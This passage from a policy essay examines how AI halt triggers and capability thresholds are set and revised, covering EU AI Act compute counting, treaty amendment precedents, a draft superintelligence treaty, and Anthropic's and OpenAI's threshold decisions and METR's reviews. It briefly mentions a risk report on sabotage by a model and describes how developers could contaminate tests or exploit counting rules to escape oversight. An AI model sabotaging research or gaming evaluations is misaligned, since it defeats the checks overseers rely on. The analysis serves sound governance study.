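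An unchanged threshold can come to cover many models that are no longer exceptional. It can also miss a few that are as capable as those the legislators had in mind, because better algorithms let developers train such models with less compute.

Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a threshold would suit a regulator with limited staff and a law aimed at the most advanced models, but it would work poorly as a halt trigger for the same reason as the Diffusion Rule's moving limit.

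#### Who decides when nothing changes

The Commission has left the threshold unchanged, which has let the law cover a growing group of developers. Parliament and the Council can't veto this, because there is no act to reject. LexisNexis notes that the Commission may decide when to adopt such acts if the law sets no date.

A court can sometimes force the Commission to act. A 2012 law on biocides, chemicals used against pests and germs, required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting substances by December 13, 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the General Court ruled that the delay was unlawful. The Commission didn't adopt the criteria until 2017.

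Article 51(3) sets no deadline, only the condition "when necessary," so a similar case would be much harder to win. A halt trigger could require the agency to publish a decision with reasons by a set date each year, even if it changes nothing, so that opponents would have something to challenge.

### Changing the count instead of the threshold

The Commission can also affect which models the Act's rules cover by issuing guidelines, which need no delegated act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer many of the questions a company faces, such as which operations count toward the 10^25 threshold and which versions count as one model. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

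Guidelines like these can change quickly. The Act defines a general-purpose model in words, so the Commission added a compute figure to the guidelines to help companies recognize one. This figure is separate from the 10^25 threshold and determines whether a developer has even the basic duties. The Commission proposed 10^22 operations when it opened its consultation on April 22, 2025, and had raised the figure to 10^23 by July 18, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

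The Commission had a sensible reason for this tenfold increase. Universities and nonprofits had trained the smaller models in its examples only for research, so those models poorly represented what the Act should cover. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models using the amount of compute in the final guidelines, and another 126 that might. The Commission consulted the public and showed a draft to national governments, but neither those governments nor Parliament could veto the final guidelines.

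#### Which operations count

The rules for counting can decide whether a model is above 10^25. Suppose a developer uses compute as follows:

| Use | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning and other later training | 2 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Synthetic data is training material produced by a program, often another AI model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. This developer is therefore just over the threshold. If the Commission stopped counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, the developer's total would fall to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply.

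The Commission couldn't easily go that far, because Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute. But the recital doesn't distinguish between public and private data. The Commission added that distinction itself, and its wording might let a developer get below the threshold just by publishing its data.

The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the model that generated the data. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 operations, uses 10^24 to generate data with it, and trains a smaller model on that data with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24, although it may have learned a great deal from a model far above the threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but only by an individual decision.

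#### Which versions count as one model

The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. If the developer keeps adding reinforcement learning, the model's total training compute grows, and a model released below the threshold can cross it later.

The same definition can also postpone the duties. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2, 2025. The Commission accepts that a release "happening now" may fall under this transition if it is based on an older pretraining run, so a product with a new name may legally count as an old model.

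A halt trigger would need its own definition of "model". If a clause stops the training of "a model" that scores 70%, the developer might resume from an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved before the test) and call the result a different model. An official who defined "model" in a guidance document would therefore decide how much training the halt covered.

Another counting rule applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company normally becomes responsible as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the Commission uses a third of the current threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also raise that figure tenfold, so a delegated act about large developers would also release some companies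 that only modify those developers' models from provider obligations.

None of these choices was obviously improper, since companies need guidance before they train and legislators can't foresee every training method. But if an official can change the counting rule more easily than the threshold, companies have good reason to lobby over the counting rule. A halt law could require the same procedure for changing the threshold and for adopting any counting rule that would change which models had to stop.

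### Arguments over delegation

Supporters of delegation can argue that legislators are poorly placed to set the threshold. Few members of Parliament could judge whether 10^25 or 10^26 operations better identifies a dangerous model, and a negotiation among 27 governments is a poor way to find out. The Commission can hire specialists and request studies, as it did through the Joint Research Centre. It can also change the threshold without reopening the rest of the Act to lobbying. In a wider negotiation, a government that wanted weaker copyright rules, for example, could demand them in exchange for its vote on the threshold.

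Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. If the same people have to examine new models, answer developers' arguments and deal with benchmarks that are no longer useful, they may have little time to prepare an amendment. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but does not specify an amount.

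Delegation also lets the elected Parliament and the government-controlled Council check the Commission. Either can block an amendment or revoke the power to make amendments without the other's agreement. A company that publishes a benchmark faces no such check when it releases a new edition.

Critics can reply that the veto is difficult to use. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, now 361 of 720, so absences and abstentions help the Commission. Members also have to notice the act within three months, when they have many other things to read. A change to a threshold's exponent attracts less attention than a new law, even if it frees a dozen companies from safety duties. Developers, however, have staff who follow such documents closely.

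The veto also applies to the act as a whole. Suppose the Commission adopts one delegated act that replaces a contaminated benchmark and raises the compute threshold tenfold. If Parliament wants the first change but opposes the second, it has to accept both or reject both. If it rejects them, the contaminated benchmark stays in the law until the Commission adopts another act. Parliament can use the threat of a veto to negotiate informally before adoption, but the Commission drafts the text.

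For the AI Act's present use of thresholds, the arguments for delegation seem stronger. If a threshold is wrong, some developers do too much safety paperwork or others do too little. The Commission can partly correct the first error by accepting rebuttals and the second by designating models. The main problem so far is that the Commission hasn't used its power to amend the thresholds, and a deadline would address that better than giving the power to someone else.

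A halt trigger would justify stricter conditions on amendment, because loosening it could release a dangerous model before anyone could correct the mistake. The legislature could require a separate act for each threshold, so that a veto of one change would leave the others in place. It could also let the agency tighten the limit under the Article 97 procedure, in which a change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, but require both to approve any loosening by a vote.

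## How treaties revise technical limits

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold for 27 countries because those countries have already agreed to follow EU law. Rival states negotiating a halt have no shared legislature. Each agrees to a particular test and score, and under general treaty law a later change binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides another procedure.

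Suppose two countries agree to stop training when a model reaches 70% on test T. Country A's best model scores 72%, so A has to stop, while country B's scores 68%, so B may continue. A new edition of the test then has fewer tasks on finding software flaws and more on moving through a network. A's model now scores 66% and B's scores 71%, so A may resume and B has to stop, although neither model has changed and B never accepted a test that would halt it. If B can refuse the new edition, the two countries apply different limits under one treaty. If it can't, whoever approved the edition has forced a sovereign state to halt training.

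Negotiators of environmental and arms-control treaties have dealt with this problem for decades.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and has 198 parties. Each listed chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, a factor that compares the damage from a tonne of it with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11, a once-common refrigerant. For each group of chemicals, a country adds up:

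calculated level = sum of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

The parties can change both the limits and these factors by a procedure called adjustment, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* page sets out. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties then try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

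An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Parties have no right to object or opt out afterward, so a country that can't accept an adjustment has to leave the protocol, which takes a year's notice.

The original voting rule favored the largest users. Under the 1987 text on the Ozone Secretariat's website, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so countries that consumed more than half could block any adjustment. In 1990 the parties replaced this requirement, according to the Ozone Secretariat's copy of the amendment, with separate majorities of the developing-country group and of the other parties. The protocol has roughly 50 parties outside the developing-country group, and 25 of them could now block an adjustment, however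 little they consume. Drafters of a halt treaty would also have to choose whether to weight votes by size. If they weighted votes by computing power, a country with more than half of the world's AI chips could veto every new test.

#### The adjustments of 1995

In December 1995, the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the limit on HCFCs, which manufacturers were using in place of the more damaging CFCs. An industrialized country's cap had been its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 3.1% of its CFC consumption that year. The parties' *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cut the 3.1% to 2.8%. For a country that had consumed 2,000 weighted tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 of CFCs, the cap fell from 5,100 to 4,800. No country had to ratify the change, which took effect for all parties on August 5, 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption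 of Adjustments* (1996).

The parties also lowered the factor for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. Each tonne now counted for less, but the change didn't let countries use more, because the protocol set each industrialized country's limit relative to its own 1991 level, calculated with the same factor. A country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 had a baseline of 700 under the old factor and 600 under the new one, and both correspond to 1,000 tonnes.

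A halt treaty could likewise set its limit relative to an old reference model, requiring training to stop once a new model's measured ability exceeded the reference model's by a set amount. A harder edition of the test would lower both models' scores, so much of the change would cancel out. Less would cancel out if the new tasks required a skill at which the reference model was unusually good or bad.

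#### Adding a new substance

Adjustments cover only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. To add a new chemical, the parties have to amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol amended it to cover HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, fast enough to double every five to seven years. The parties adopted the amendment in October 2016 after seven years of negotiation. It took effect in January 2019, and by October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it. The other 23 have no obligation under the protocol to reduce HFCs.

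AI developers could make a similar switch. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning. Under a treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol, states could tighten the pretraining limit in little more than a year, but a new limit on reinforcement learning might take a decade and leave some states out.

The drafters would therefore have to decide whether replacing a test counts as an adjustment or an amendment. If it is an adjustment, a majority can bind a state to a test that didn't exist when it joined. If it is an amendment, a state that benefits from the outdated test can keep it by not ratifying the new one.

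#### Experts and blocking groups

The parties must base adjustments on assessments by expert panels. The panels have no vote, but they shape the choices by judging which reductions are technically feasible and how much damage each chemical does. Groups of countries large enough to block either majority hold most of the power. A single country can hold up a consensus, but it has less bargaining power than it would with a veto, because the others can vote instead.

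States can also check reported figures against atmospheric measurements. The Ozone Secretariat's account of the parties' November 2026 meeting describes a continuing gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the levels scientists observe in the air. The parties asked their scientific panel for more analysis but couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. An AI treaty would have no comparable outside measurement of AI ability, so its experts would have more influence over the outcome.

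### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. These lists are called schedules, and Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals.

An ordinary amendment to the convention fails if a single state votes against it, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. Under Article XV, changes to the lists take a faster route, as do administrative and technical changes to most other annexes. The drafters excluded certain rules on confidentiality and on challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another, from the faster route, so nobody can weaken those rules by calling a change technical.

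Any state may propose a change to the lists. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, evaluates the proposal. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, then recommends adopting or rejecting it. If the council can't reach consensus, the recommendation needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members. The recommendation stands unless a state objects within 90 days. If one does, the conference of all member states decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

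One state can therefore delay a change but can't veto it, and a state that loses the vote still has to comply.

#### The novichok case

In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a novichok nerve agent. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The chemical was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, which hadn't changed since 1997. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of novichoks to Schedule 1.

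| Step | Time limit | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | None | October 16, 2018 |
| Director-general's evaluation | 60 days | December 14, 2018 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days | January 14, 2019 |
| Objection | 90 days after the recommendation | April 9, 2019 |
| Conference decision | Next session | November 27, 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days after official notice | June 7, 2020 |

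*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains why this took so long. The Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but didn't block it. Russia had meanwhile submitted its own package of five additions, which the Council rejected, largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one of the five didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. After Russia revised its package, the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus.

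The process took 600 days. Without an objection, the Western proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months sooner. At the fastest doubling rate considered earlier, AI models' time horizons would grow about 45-fold in 600 days.

In August 2020, less than three months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on it, though the agent combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Using the agent as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical for that purpose. The lists only determine what states declare and inspectors check. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the convention's warning that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

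A halt treaty could ban the training of models with certain dangerous abilities and use named tests only to decide which models inspectors examine. An outdated test would weaken enforcement without making a dangerous model legal. But the halt would not be automatic for a model that the tests missed, because states would have to agree that it had the forbidden abilities.

#### Knowledge as a source of influence

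The OPCW's staff had no vote, but their judgment of one chemical helped defeat a package of five. Russia's objection gave Russia time to revise the package and try again. States that know more than others also have an advantage before any procedure begins. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered novichoks in 2011, but they lacked the information to verify the published claims. Diplomats took up the question only after the Salisbury attack, when OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

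The country with the best AI evaluators could have a similar advantage. If it found that a test missed a dangerous ability, it could choose when to tell the other countries, and might wait until its own company's model was safely below the new limit.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a halt. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt such an agreement.

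The draft sets three limits on training compute:

| Training | Operations | Rule above that level |
|---|---|---|
| New models | 10^24 | Ban |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | 10^23 | Ban |
| Any training run | 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |

The highest of these limits is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold and a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The lowest is about what 16 H100 chips can compute in a week.

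Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their plan therefore limits compute and gives tests a secondary role. A new Coalition Technical Body would choose and update the tests, and could run them on permitted models to find out whether the compute limits needed to change. It could also pause a monitored training run that showed worrying abilities, but it would decide by judgment, with no set score.

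#### Who may change the limits

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and they would have to agree on every decision. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general, who would propose changes to the limits. If waiting posed a security risk, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

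Other parties would have no vote and no right to block a change. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The draft lets the Council admit more members, each of which would gain a veto.

A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. But during those months it would have to surrender or disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A smaller state would therefore gain little influence over the limits by threatening to leave.

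The United States and China would have most of the authority. They would receive all the technical body's information and run their own verification, while other parties might get only summaries of test results. The director-general would have real power for 30 days at a time, and neither country alone could remove the director-general.

#### Tightening and loosening under the draft

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. The same rule makes the agreement just as hard to tighten, since either country could veto a lower limit. The draft also does not restrict the emergency power to tightening limits.

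Loosening a limit for just 30 days could do lasting damage. Suppose the director-general raised the main limit to 10^26 so that governments could train a model to defend against cyberattacks. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips, running at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, could complete a training run of that size in 30 days. The limit would then return to 10^24, but the model would still exist. A mistaken tightening would delay training by a month. As a safeguard, the draft lets either country's inspectors refuse to approve the run. Restricting the emergency power to tightening limits would add another.

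Exceptions are an easier way to loosen the rules than formally raising the limit, which would need both countries' active approval. The technical body could allow runs above 10^24 for activities that the director-general considered safe, such as medical technology, unless a Council member vetoed the exception.

A deadlock would also loosen the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit that keeps the effective threshold constant after t years is:

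L(t) = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

If AI training became 27 times as efficient over three years, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 operations to about 3.7 × 10^22 to offset the gain. If either country vetoed the reductions, developers could still use 10^24 operations, which would then produce as capable a model as 2.7 × 10^25 did at the start. The draft treaty would ban most of the research behind such gains, so actual progress should be slower, but only if inspectors could enforce the ban.

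Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for numerical caps, which they expect to prevent disputes over the meaning of words. But states disputed the formula for estimating a test's yield, so a numerical cap can still lead to disputes over measurement. Computing operations are easier to count than explosive yields were to estimate from a distance, at least when inspectors can enter the data center.

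### Making tightening easier than loosening

None of these procedures requires fewer votes to tighten a limit than to loosen it, but a halt treaty could. For example, it might allow a two-thirds majority to lower the limit but require consensus to raise it.

The best reason to require every state's consent before loosening a test is that states can reverse an unnecessary halt but can't reliably undo the creation of a dangerous model, especially once someone has copied its weights. The rule would also protect states with few experts. A proposal to replace some of a test's tasks may look like routine maintenance, and a small delegation might not realize that it raises the effective threshold. Supporters would have to explain the change to get that delegation's consent.

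The disadvantage is that errors would accumulate in one direction. Suppose the danger really begins at 160 points on a capability index, and experts estimate that level afresh each year with a typical error of 4 points either way. If states adopt every lower estimate but can never agree to raise the limit, the limit after n reviews is the lowest estimate so far:

limit = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If the experts' errors were independent and normally distributed, the limit would average about 155 after five reviews and 154 after ten, even though the experts were unbiased. One badly mistaken estimate, perhaps from a contaminated test, could hold the limit down for as long as a single state found the lower limit useful. Drafters could reduce this problem by making each tightening expire after a year or two unless a majority renewed it.

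States might also refuse to join if other states could tighten the limit and there were no way to correct a mistake. There is little evidence on this. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, even though a majority of parties can bind the rest to deeper cuts. But the parties could usually find substitute chemicals and could decline amendments that covered new ones, and developing countries received money to comply. In November 2026 the parties agreed on another $695 million for 2027–2029. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no equivalent substitute. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if those weren't enough.

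If tightening and loosening a test require different votes, someone must also decide which a new test does, and it may do both. In the example of countries A and B, the new edition releases A's model and halts B's. A would call this a tightening so that a majority could adopt it over B's opposition, while B would call it a loosening, which it could block by withholding its consent. If the treaty's technical staff classified the change, they would determine which vote applied and, very likely, which country had to halt its model.

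The treaty could avoid the classification by making the new test's adoption and the old one's retirement separate decisions. A majority could add the new edition, and training would have to stop at the threshold on either edition, so adding a test could only tighten the rule and removing one could only loosen it. In the example, both A and B would have to stop until the states agreed to retire the old edition. If retirement required unanimity, any state that benefited from a contaminated test could keep it in force. Drafters might therefore let a large majority retire a test once independent evaluators had shown that it no longer measured the intended ability.

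## What happens when no test can settle the question

A legislature or treaty body may have to retire a test that no longer works before anyone has built a replacement. The halt clause still specifies a score of 70%, but nobody can produce a valid score to compare with it. The default rule covers this gap.

If drafters don't specify what happens when no test can settle the question, the rule still has a default. The invented clause stops training "if a model scores 70% or more," so training may continue when a model has no valid score. The wait for a valid test can last months. AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range.

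### Three possible defaults

A rule can treat the threshold as crossed, treat it as not crossed, or pass the decision to named people.

If the rule treats the threshold as crossed, training stops until the developer shows that its model is below the dangerous level. Regulators similarly keep new medicines off the market until the manufacturer shows that they are safe and effective. The halt gives the developer good reason to pay for a new test. But the rule also stops models that nobody considers dangerous, unless it exempts those clearly weaker than a model that has already passed. A saboteur could also contaminate the current test by publishing its answers, which would halt the whole industry.

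If the rule treats the threshold as not crossed when no test can settle the question, the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, usually with fewer staff and less access than the developer. The developer benefits from every month without a test, and could dispute each proposed replacement or even leak the old test's answers.

If named people decide, the burden of proof depends on the question they have to answer. When the evidence is thin, officials who must show that a model has crossed the threshold will let training continue, but officials who must rule out a crossing will stop it. The rule also has to specify whether training continues while they deliberate.

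| Default | Who must produce evidence | Result if nobody does | Who gains from a slow replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as crossed | Developer | Training stops | Competitors that the rule exempts |
| Treat as not crossed | Regulator | Training continues | Developer |
| Named people decide | Depends on the question | Depends on the interim rule | Whoever the interim rule favors |

The better default depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is above the dangerous level, H the cost of halting a safe model and L the cost of letting a dangerous one continue. Halting has the lower expected cost when:

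p × L > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + L)

If wrongly continuing is 50 times as harmful as wrongly halting, officials should halt whenever the probability that continuing is wrong exceeds about 2%. This threshold doesn't settle much by itself, since people disagree widely about how harmful wrongly continuing would be, and the test that failed was supposed to help estimate the probability.

A legislature can still use the last valid result. Suppose the best model's time horizon was a quarter of the limit when the test failed. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach the limit about seven months later. The legislature could let training continue for the first three months and treat the threshold as crossed after that. The margin allows for models improving faster than expected, and the deadline gives developers a reason to help replace the test.

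### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has faced this problem under its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one before. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to "pause the development and deployment process" if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. A high score stopped training only if the safeguards weren't ready.

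Anthropic wrote in its log of policy updates that, under the October 2024 version, "reaching certain Capability Thresholds requires us to upgrade" safeguards. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and one for the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling."

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic could deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds." Otherwise, it needed stricter safeguards first. Anthropic followed this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 standard. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could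 not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

The next hard case concerned AI R&D-4, the lower of the two AI research thresholds set in March 2025. A model would cross it by being able to do the entire job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company used tests to rule this out, since a model that fails tasks much easier than the job surely can't do the job. Passing those tasks doesn't show whether it can.

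Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, scored too high for these tests to be of much use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model had "roughly reached" the scores the company had set in advance for ruling out the higher level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate the entry-level job with current or near-future tools. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

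A team called Takeoff Intel wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a second team criticized it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the final decision, rather than the employees. In effect, Anthropic had passed the decision to named people on its own staff, when its own product was at stake.

As a precaution, Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training and counted the best score any of them achieved. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, written to the AI R&D-4 standard, so that its compliance would not depend on a "difficult and subjective" judgment about capabilities. It therefore did part of what that level required without finding that the model had reached it. Anthropic acknowledged that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult."

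#### METR's criticism of the survey

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in an assessment published in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

The miscount matters less than the other problems. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer no, the share of all staff who would answer yes could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. A larger survey would lower that limit but could not correct a mistake that most of the staff share. METR had seen such a mistake in its 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer.

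METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the company's risk report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. Some of this evidence appeared only after the release. Anthropic seems to have been right about the model, but a rule that treated the threshold as crossed would have made Anthropic wait for better evidence.

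Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for making that decision had broken down. He also considered every other company's system worse.

### OpenAI's precautionary classification

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and resolved a similar doubt the other way. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. It had made a similar decision about biological risks when it released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025.

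*Common Elements* quotes OpenAI's framework, which applies the High label to capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm." OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with High capabilities. If the capabilities are rated Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

The two companies were judging different abilities. For AI self-improvement, the category closest to AI R&D-4, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High. The precaution was also fairly easy to accept, since OpenAI could still release the model with extra safeguards. If a High rating had ended a training run worth billions of dollars, the company would have had a much stronger motive to find that the model did not reach it.

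Drafters could make the default that applies when no valid test exists less drastic than the halt itself. A developer might have to tighten security, admit outside evaluators and start no larger training runs, but could keep working with the models it already has. A regulator would find such a rule easier to apply when in doubt, but it would offer less protection if one of those models was already dangerous.

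### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a "binary trigger" under which the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new version dropped that pledge. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

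Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review, and includes an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors." The company still promised to delay development in one situation, if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument about competitors is serious, because if one careful company stops, a less careful one may take the lead and the danger remains. But the new condition makes a halt depend on how the company's leaders judge both the risk and their rivals. No particular test result obliges the company to stop, so a test that has stopped being informative no longer counts against it. The timing shows how quickly a company can withdraw a voluntary halt rule when the rule becomes inconvenient, though it doesn't show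 that the trouble with Opus 4.6's tests caused the revision.

### How Anthropic assesses its latest models

Anthropic can avoid the question for some models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable one. If Anthropic has assessed the stronger model correctly, it needs less evidence about the weaker one. This reasoning can't help with the strongest model, where a halt rule matters most.

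For the frontier, Anthropic now looks at the speed of research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, contains the threshold described earlier, a twofold acceleration plausibly caused by AI.

The July policy kept the factor of two but changed the baseline. The 2025 policy had compared progress with the average rate from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. According to Cotra, the July policy instead uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. If capabilities had risen by 10 points a year on average and by 14 a year in the fastest period, doubling the average would give a threshold of 20 points a year, while doubling the fastest rate would give 28. A change of baseline can therefore raise the threshold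 even if the written factor is still two. This example doesn't show the size of the actual shift, because the two policies also measure progress differently.

The company's August Risk Report rated the danger from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. The report's public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version that METR read was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and the company called exceeding two "plausible," though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

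METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

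### METR's judgment in place of a score

METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic in November. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

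Most of the METR staff involved judged that there had been a roughly twofold acceleration on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Other figures for the acceleration vary with the choice of models and measures. Lorica reports the results with other companies' models and the range across methods, Brinsa gives METR's calculation from the private August report, and Mowshowitz lists the rest:

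| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| The same measure with newer internal models | About 1.9 times |
| Results including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 times |
| Range across ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

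If a law required a halt at a factor of two, these figures would not settle whether it applied. The result would depend on the burden of proof, even though outside experts gave a more informative answer than a saturated test could. Officials would probably let training continue if they had to prove that Anthropic had reached two, but they would have to stop it if they had to rule that out.

#### The redactions

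Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that the company had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the unredacted report might not settle the matter.

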